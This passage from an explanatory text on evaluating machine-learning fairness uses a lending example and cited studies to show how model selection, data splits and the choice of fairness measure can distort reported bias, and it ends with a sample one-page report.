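When there are more than two possible outcomes, the developer also has to average over the outcomes. Han and colleagues used a dataset of biographies in which a model predicts a person's profession. With 28 professions and four groups, defined by gender and by whether the person's home country is wealthy, there are 112 true positive rates. They compared two versions of one model, saved after the fifth and ninth passes through the training data. For DJs, the later version was reasonably fair between richer and poorer countries but not between men and women. The earlier version was unfair in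 both comparisons, though its true positive rates were higher overall. For paralegals, the earlier version looked fairer but was much worse for all four groups.

Han and colleagues conclude that nobody can say which version is fairer without choosing how to average. They ask researchers to state and justify each choice, report the size of each group, and publish a confusion matrix for each group, which counts every combination of true and predicted outcome. For the lender, these are the eight counts behind the original gap. The biographies require 4 × 28² = 3,136 counts, which is still manageable, and anyone who prefers a different average can calculate it from them.

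### Individual answers

Even a full set of counts doesn't show who received which decision. Suppose the lender retrains its baseline, and the new version accepts 15 qualified group B applicants whom the old one refused but refuses 15 other qualified group B applicants whom the old one accepted. All eight counts stay the same, although 30 people get a different decision.

In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) looked for changes of this kind after quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its parameters less precisely. They compressed ten language models in five ways each and compared the answers of the 50 compressed models with those of the originals on 13 bias datasets, using 5.1 million answers in all.

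On one dataset of multi-turn conversations, 21% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased even though the overall bias score showed no statistically significant change. For example, if 105 answers in 1,000 become biased and another 105 stop being biased, the total stays the same. On two multiple-choice datasets, including BBQ, 13% to 14% of answers flipped.

The multiple-choice figures are more reliable than those for the written answers, which an automatic judge classified as biased or unbiased. On some datasets, only about half of the changes it detected were real, so the 21% may be too high.

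Answers were most likely to flip when the original model had been unsure. On most datasets, fewer than 2% of the confident answers changed, compared with 10% to 20% of the uncertain ones. Slightly rewording a question might also flip many of the uncertain answers, so compression may not be the only cause. Stronger compression changed more of the overall bias measures. Storing parameters in 8 bits significantly changed 2% of them, while the 4-bit methods significantly changed between 9% and 13%. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

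The flips don't always balance out within a group, so they can matter to more people than just a developer who had checked particular answers before compressing the model. On BBQ, biased answers about men rose by 18.6% in one compressed model, and biased answers about short people fell by 14.1% in another. Across the compressed versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, the changes for these two groups were +7% and −10.3%. Averaged over all the models, they were only +1.6% and −1.1%. Hua and colleagues therefore recommend testing the compressed model itself and reporting results by group.

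### The order of inspection and the problem of small groups

A sensible order starts with the cheapest checks:

1. Write down the accuracy term and the fairness term separately, next to the values for a random model and a constant one.
2. List every group's rates and its number of people, for each true outcome, and note the direction of each difference.
3. Combine attributes two at a time and look for the lowest rates.
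4. If the model replaces an older one, match their answers person by person and count the changes in each direction for each group.

The third step is where chance causes the most trouble. If n is the number of qualified people in a subgroup, the typical chance error in its true positive rate is

√(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

At a rate of 0.80, the typical error is 0.028 for 200 people, 0.057 for 50 and 0.126 for ten. Group B's rate of 0.60 in the country is more than three typical errors below 0.80, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But if the lender splits its 500 qualified applicants into 50 subgroups of ten, and the model's true acceptance rate is 0.80 in every subgroup, there is still about an 81% chance that at least one subgroup will show a rate of 0.50 or less.

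The contrast between "mother" and "grandfather" may be partly an effect of this kind. StereoSet has about 50 items for each gender word, and the development set should contain about ten such words. If the ensemble treated all ten alike, the highest and lowest stereotype scores would typically differ by about 21 points by chance, compared with the actual difference of 25.

Small groups can also distort the averages. The training data in Han and colleagues' study include 221 rappers, and about 1% of them, or two people, are women from outside the wealthy countries. The test set is smaller and may contain only one such woman, in which case her group's true positive rate for rappers would be either 0 or 1. An unweighted average over professions would then give rappers as much weight as professors, who number more than 21,000.

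The lender needs about 60 qualified people in a subgroup to measure a rate of about 0.80 to within 0.10 with 95% confidence, and about 250 to measure it to within 0.05. If a subgroup is too small, the lender can wait for more applications or merge it with a similar subgroup, but merging may hide the difference the lender is looking for. If a subgroup has only ten people, it is better to read their files.

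## Selecting models and reporting results

The chance errors that make small subgroups hard to measure also affect which model is selected, because a search favours models whose test scores were raised by chance. Choosing among several fairness measures or ways of splitting the data has the same effect, whether a person does it on purpose or a search program does it automatically.

### Luck among fifty models

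The standard error of the gap, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is

standard error = √(a × (1 − a) / n_A + b × (1 − b) / n_B)

where a and b are the two groups' true positive rates and n_A and n_B are their numbers of qualified people. For the repaired model this is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 400 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 100), or about 0.043. Nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from group B.

Suppose the lender trains 50 models that are all as good as the repaired one, with independent errors. The lowest of 50 normal draws averages about 2.25 standard errors below the mean, so group A's measured lead over group B would average about 0.004 in the model with the lowest draw. (The smallest absolute gap averages about 0.013, because the lowest draw sometimes puts group B ahead, and that counts as a gap too.) The lender would report that it had almost closed the gap, but the model would have a gap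 of 0.10 in use.

Luck can also make a model look repaired. If the lender retrained its baseline 50 times without collecting any new data on group B, the luckiest version would show a gap of about 0.09 instead of 0.20, slightly smaller than the repaired model's real gap.

In practice the effect is smaller, because the lender would probably test all 50 models on the same people. Most of the models will misclassify an applicant with an unusual file, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.75, the luckiest of the 50 repaired models would show a gap of about 0.05. The error that the models share doesn't affect which one is selected, but it still affects their measured gaps. If the group B applicants in the test set happen to be easy cases, every model looks fairer than it is.

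In a combined score, luck in the fairness term counts in proportion to that term's weight. With weight w on accuracy, and normal errors that are independent of each other and of how good the models really are,

share of the winner's excess due to fairness noise = (1 − w)² × noise variance / variance of the score

The share is the fraction of the winner's lead over the average candidate that would be lost on new data. If w is 0.5, the noise variance is 0.0018 and the candidates' measured scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 (a variance of 0.0009), the share is 0.25 × 0.0018 / 0.0009, or one half. A winner that leads by 0.06 would then lose about 0.03.

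### Different splits, different winners

Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, show how much a fairness result can depend on the way a developer splits the data. They trained four kinds of model with Fairlearn to reduce the gap in acceptance rates between men and women, and repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. The table shows each model's average gap and its gap on the split where logistic regression did best.

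| Model | Boston mortgages: average | Boston mortgages: that split | German Credit: average | German Credit: that split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.08% | 6.74% | 9.22% | 0.80% |
| Decision tree | 10.61% | 12.79% | 8.92% | 6.27% |
| Random forest | 9.47% | 10.92% | 8.59% | 3.59% |
| Support vector machine | 9.01% | 8.40% | 8.13% | 5.01% |

On the mortgage data, logistic regression is about twice as unfair as the others on average, but a developer who ran only that one split would have called it the fairest. On German Credit, the four averages are within about a point of each other and the dataset has only 1,000 records, so there may be no real difference between the models.

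Black and colleagues call this d-hacking, short for discrimination-hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. D-hacking can be deliberate, but a developer who doesn't think to repeat the split will do it by accident.

More random splits don't help if the model will be used somewhere else. When Black and colleagues trained on one area of Boston and tested on another, logistic regression's gap rose from 8.69% to 30.63%, although its accuracy improved by ten points. The random forest had the smallest gap in the first area, but in the second its gap was more than twice that of the support vector machine.

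### Convenient definitions

The lender can also improve its score by changing the definition of fairness. The baseline's equal-weight score is 0.84 if the gap is measured in true positive rates, 0.89 in acceptance rates and 0.94 in false positive rates.

In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) cite the COMPAS dispute to show how much depends on the choice of fairness measure. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied to ProPublica that black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica's criticism and Northpointe's reply can both be true, because base rates of reoffending differ between the groups. Meding and Hagendorff don't accuse either side of choosing its measure in bad faith.

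They then tried it themselves on an American survey of medical spending, training a model to predict how much care people would use. Of 12 fairness measures, eight indicated bias against black people and four against white people. In a simulation where the model was far more accurate for one group than for the other (a difference of 0.7), three measures still showed no significant bias, including the gap in acceptance rates.

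Someone can also keep the same measure but change which groups they compare. The survey contains 134 yes-or-no attributes, and with that many tests, a few will show a gap by chance. The usual safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests and so widens every confidence interval. For race, the gap in true positive rates was 12.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 23.8. The correction widened the interval to between −9.3 and 33.4, so this gap was no longer significant, but the 8.4-point gap in acceptance rates still was.

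The correction reduces false alarms, but it can also help a company avoid finding bias. Without the correction, the 95% interval for the repaired model's gap is 0.02 to 0.18. If the lender added 133 irrelevant attributes to its audit and corrected for all of them, the interval would be −0.05 to 0.25, and the lender could report finding no significant gap. Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing the attributes before looking at the data. The lender should also avoid presenting a wide interval as evidence of fairness, since it only means that there isn't enough data to tell whether the model is fair.

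Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured how much a fairness result can change when the model and the fairness measure stay the same. Their models predicted which low-income Americans had public health insurance. The fairness measure was the larger of two gaps, the widest difference between racial groups in true positive rate and the widest in false positive rate. The study evaluated each model in 28 ways by comparing white people with everyone else or keeping all the groups separate, keeping or dropping small groups, and using the full test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles only.

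For 94.51% of 61,440 models, changing only the evaluation moved the gap by at least 0.9. A model with a typical amount of variation had a gap of 0.638 under the standard evaluation and 0 under the most favourable one. Tiny groups probably explain much of this variation, since the smallest made up only 0.01% of the data.

Simson and colleagues propose addressing this with multiverse analysis, a method from psychology. The developer lists the plausible choices, runs every combination and publishes all the results. Running 28 evaluations of a finished model takes little computation because it needs no retraining. Studying the choices made while building the model takes more, but a random 1% of the combinations identified the most important choices almost as well as the full set. In this case, those choices were the cut-off and the method of splitting the data. Simson and colleagues warn against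 using the analysis to find the combination with the best fairness result, which would bring back the problem of selection luck.

### Comparing fairness methods on equal terms

Since 2016, hundreds of papers have claimed to improve on Hardt and colleagues' method of giving each group its own cut-off. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) argues that two errors distorted the comparisons behind these claims. Hardt helped invent the original method, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the paper's code and detailed results are public.

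One error was to compare methods at different tolerance levels. Developers usually applied the cut-off method to make error rates exactly equal, while other methods left a small gap. In the lending example, refusing 80 people in group A closes the gap entirely and lowers accuracy to 0.80. Refusing only 60 leaves a gap of 0.05 and accuracy at 0.82. A paper that compared the two results might credit a new method with two points of accuracy that came only from the looser limit.

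The other error was to start from unequal base models. If a rival method's model would be 91% accurate without any fairness requirement and the cut-off method's model would be 88% accurate, the rival starts three points ahead. Cruz and Hardt remove this advantage by "unprocessing" each model, which means keeping its scores but choosing the cut-offs that give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how accurate the underlying model is, and they can then apply the cut-off method to the same scores at any tolerance.

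They combined four standard learning algorithms with five fairness methods and also ran the algorithms alone, which gave 20 combinations. For each dataset, they trained every combination with 50 random settings. In all, they trained 11,000 models for 11 evaluations on six datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records each. They chose models and cut-offs on one part of the data and measured the results on another, so that luck in the selection did not inflate the results.

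In every evaluation, Cruz and Hardt took the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy and varied its cut-offs. Allowing for chance, the results matched or beat those of all the other models at every tolerance. On three of the five main datasets, the most accurate model had come from a fairness method, so such methods can help produce better scores.

The study covers only tabular data, but the 2026 benchmark of image and multimodal models described earlier supports the same conclusion. Like other comparisons that use only accuracy and a gap between groups, it can't detect levelling down. A developer can reasonably conclude that a complicated fairness method is worth using only if it beats separate cut-offs for each group on an equally good model. This doesn't settle whether separate cut-offs are acceptable at all.

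### What each defence costs

The easiest defence is to write down the measure, the groups, the weights and the combining rule before training anything. Meding and Hagendorff suggest that researchers register these choices with a journal, and a lender could send a dated copy to its auditor. This makes the choices harder to change later. If the lender discovers that its clerks had marked down group B, it should still change the measure, and publish the scores under both the old and new measures.

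A fresh test set removes selection luck as long as nobody has used it to choose anything. However, setting one aside splits the data, which makes estimates less precise. If the lender keeps half of its 1,000 applicants for the final test, the standard error of the gap rises from 0.043 to 0.060. The test set also becomes less effective against selection luck if developers keep returning to it after disappointing results.

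Confidence intervals are very easy to calculate, but they are not enough on their own because an ordinary interval assumes that nobody picked the model for its result. The luckiest of the 50 models would have an interval of roughly −0.06 to 0.07, which excludes its true gap of 0.10.

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) suggests keeping some measures secret, since people can't game a measure they don't know about. The lender's risk department could quietly check each group's true positive rate against the old model's. But secrets leak, or people work them out, so Manheim thinks secret measures work best if they are used once and then replaced, like exam questions. Secrecy also makes it harder for applicants and regulators to trust the result. Hiding a measure from a search program is easier, because the developer only has to leave it out of the search. But if the developer reruns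 the search after every failed check, the program is in effect optimising that measure too.

Randomising the weights makes gaming less rewarding. Manheim objects that people may find this unfair and that random weights match the real goal less well. It would also hardly work in the lending example. Suppose the lender draws the accuracy weight at random from its managers' range, 0.56 to 0.77, after the developers have submitted their models. Levelling down beats the baseline at any weight below 0.714, so it would still score higher about three times in four.

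Using several measures helps if the same trick doesn't work on all of them. Manheim points out that testing pupils in more subjects does nothing about cheating. The lender would have this problem if it added the gap in acceptance rates to its score, because the levelled-down model also closes that gap. It would be better to add group A's true positive rate.

A fixed standard puts less pressure on a measure than a reward for maximising it, but people can start to treat a limit as a target. Manheim gives the example of airlines that tried to schedule crews as close to the legal maximum hours as possible once they had to log those hours. If the lender allows false positive rates of up to 0.15, its developers may let the rates drift up from 0.10.

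Comparing fewer models reduces the effect of luck. With five equally good models instead of 50, the smallest measured gap would be about 0.05 rather than close to 0, even with independent errors. But a smaller search is also less likely to find a model that really is fairer. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that when a system has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory model that performs equally well almost always exists. They propose that the law require companies to make a reasonable search for one. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) offer a method for this search, within hard limits on error rates, in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*.

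A legal duty to search for less discriminatory algorithms could encourage d-hacking. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) relays a warning that companies required to report fairness improvements on their training data may manipulate the results. A lender can search as widely as it likes if it tests the chosen model on data it didn't use in the search. For most lenders, fixing the selection rule in advance and keeping a fresh test set will do more to prevent manipulation than secrecy or random weights.

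### One ranking with its parts

One could reasonably object to publishing so many numbers. The lender still has to pick one model, and readers given a page of separate figures will rank the models themselves, perhaps carelessly or to suit their own interests.

The decision does need a ranking, but the ranking can include the figures it is based on. The table below ranks the lender's models by the stricter score, which is the lower of rescaled accuracy and the worst group's true positive rate. The last column shows where each model ranks under a weighted sum of accuracy and 1 − gap, across the managers' whole range of weights.

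| Rank | Model | Stricter score | Accuracy | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | False positive rate | Rank under a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repaired | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 2 | Baseline | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | Levelled-down | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | Approve-all | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |

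A manager with little time can read only the first two columns. Anyone who disagrees with the score can see what the lender gave up and rank the models differently. The lender should also publish a plot of accuracy against the worst group's rate, with the Pareto front marked.

### A report on the lender's model

Suppose the lender fixed its score and limits before training, used older data to choose the repaired model, then tested it once on 1,000 new applicants and got the same results as before. Its report could fit on a page. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

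| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Replace the baseline with the repaired model |
| Harm to reduce | Refusing loans to people who would repay, most often in group B |
| Score | The lower of rescaled accuracy and the worst group's true positive rate |
| Limits | True positive rate of at least 0.90 in group A; false positive rate of at most 0.15 in each group |
| Search | Four models, all listed in the ranking |
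| Group A counts | Qualified: 360 accepted, 40 refused. Unqualified: 40 accepted, 360 refused |
| Group B counts | Qualified: 80 accepted, 20 refused. Unqualified: 10 accepted, 90 refused |
| Result | 0.78, against 0.70 for the baseline |
| Accuracy | 0.89 (0.87 to 0.91) |
| True positive rates | A: 0.90 (0.87 to 0.93). B: 0.80 (0.72 to 0.88) |
| Gap | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.18) |
| False positive rates | A: 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13). B: 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16), so the true rate could be just over the limit |
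| Other definitions | Gap in acceptance rates: 0.05. Gap in false positive rates: 0 |
| Changes from the baseline | Ten more qualified people accepted in group B; no other decisions changed. If changes were equally likely in either direction, all ten would be improvements about once in 1,000 times |
| Still unknown | Whether group B's late payments are recorded correctly; the rates for subgroups with fewer than about 60 qualified people |
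| Next review | After 1,000 more applications, or as soon as more than 15% of the borrowers in either group default |
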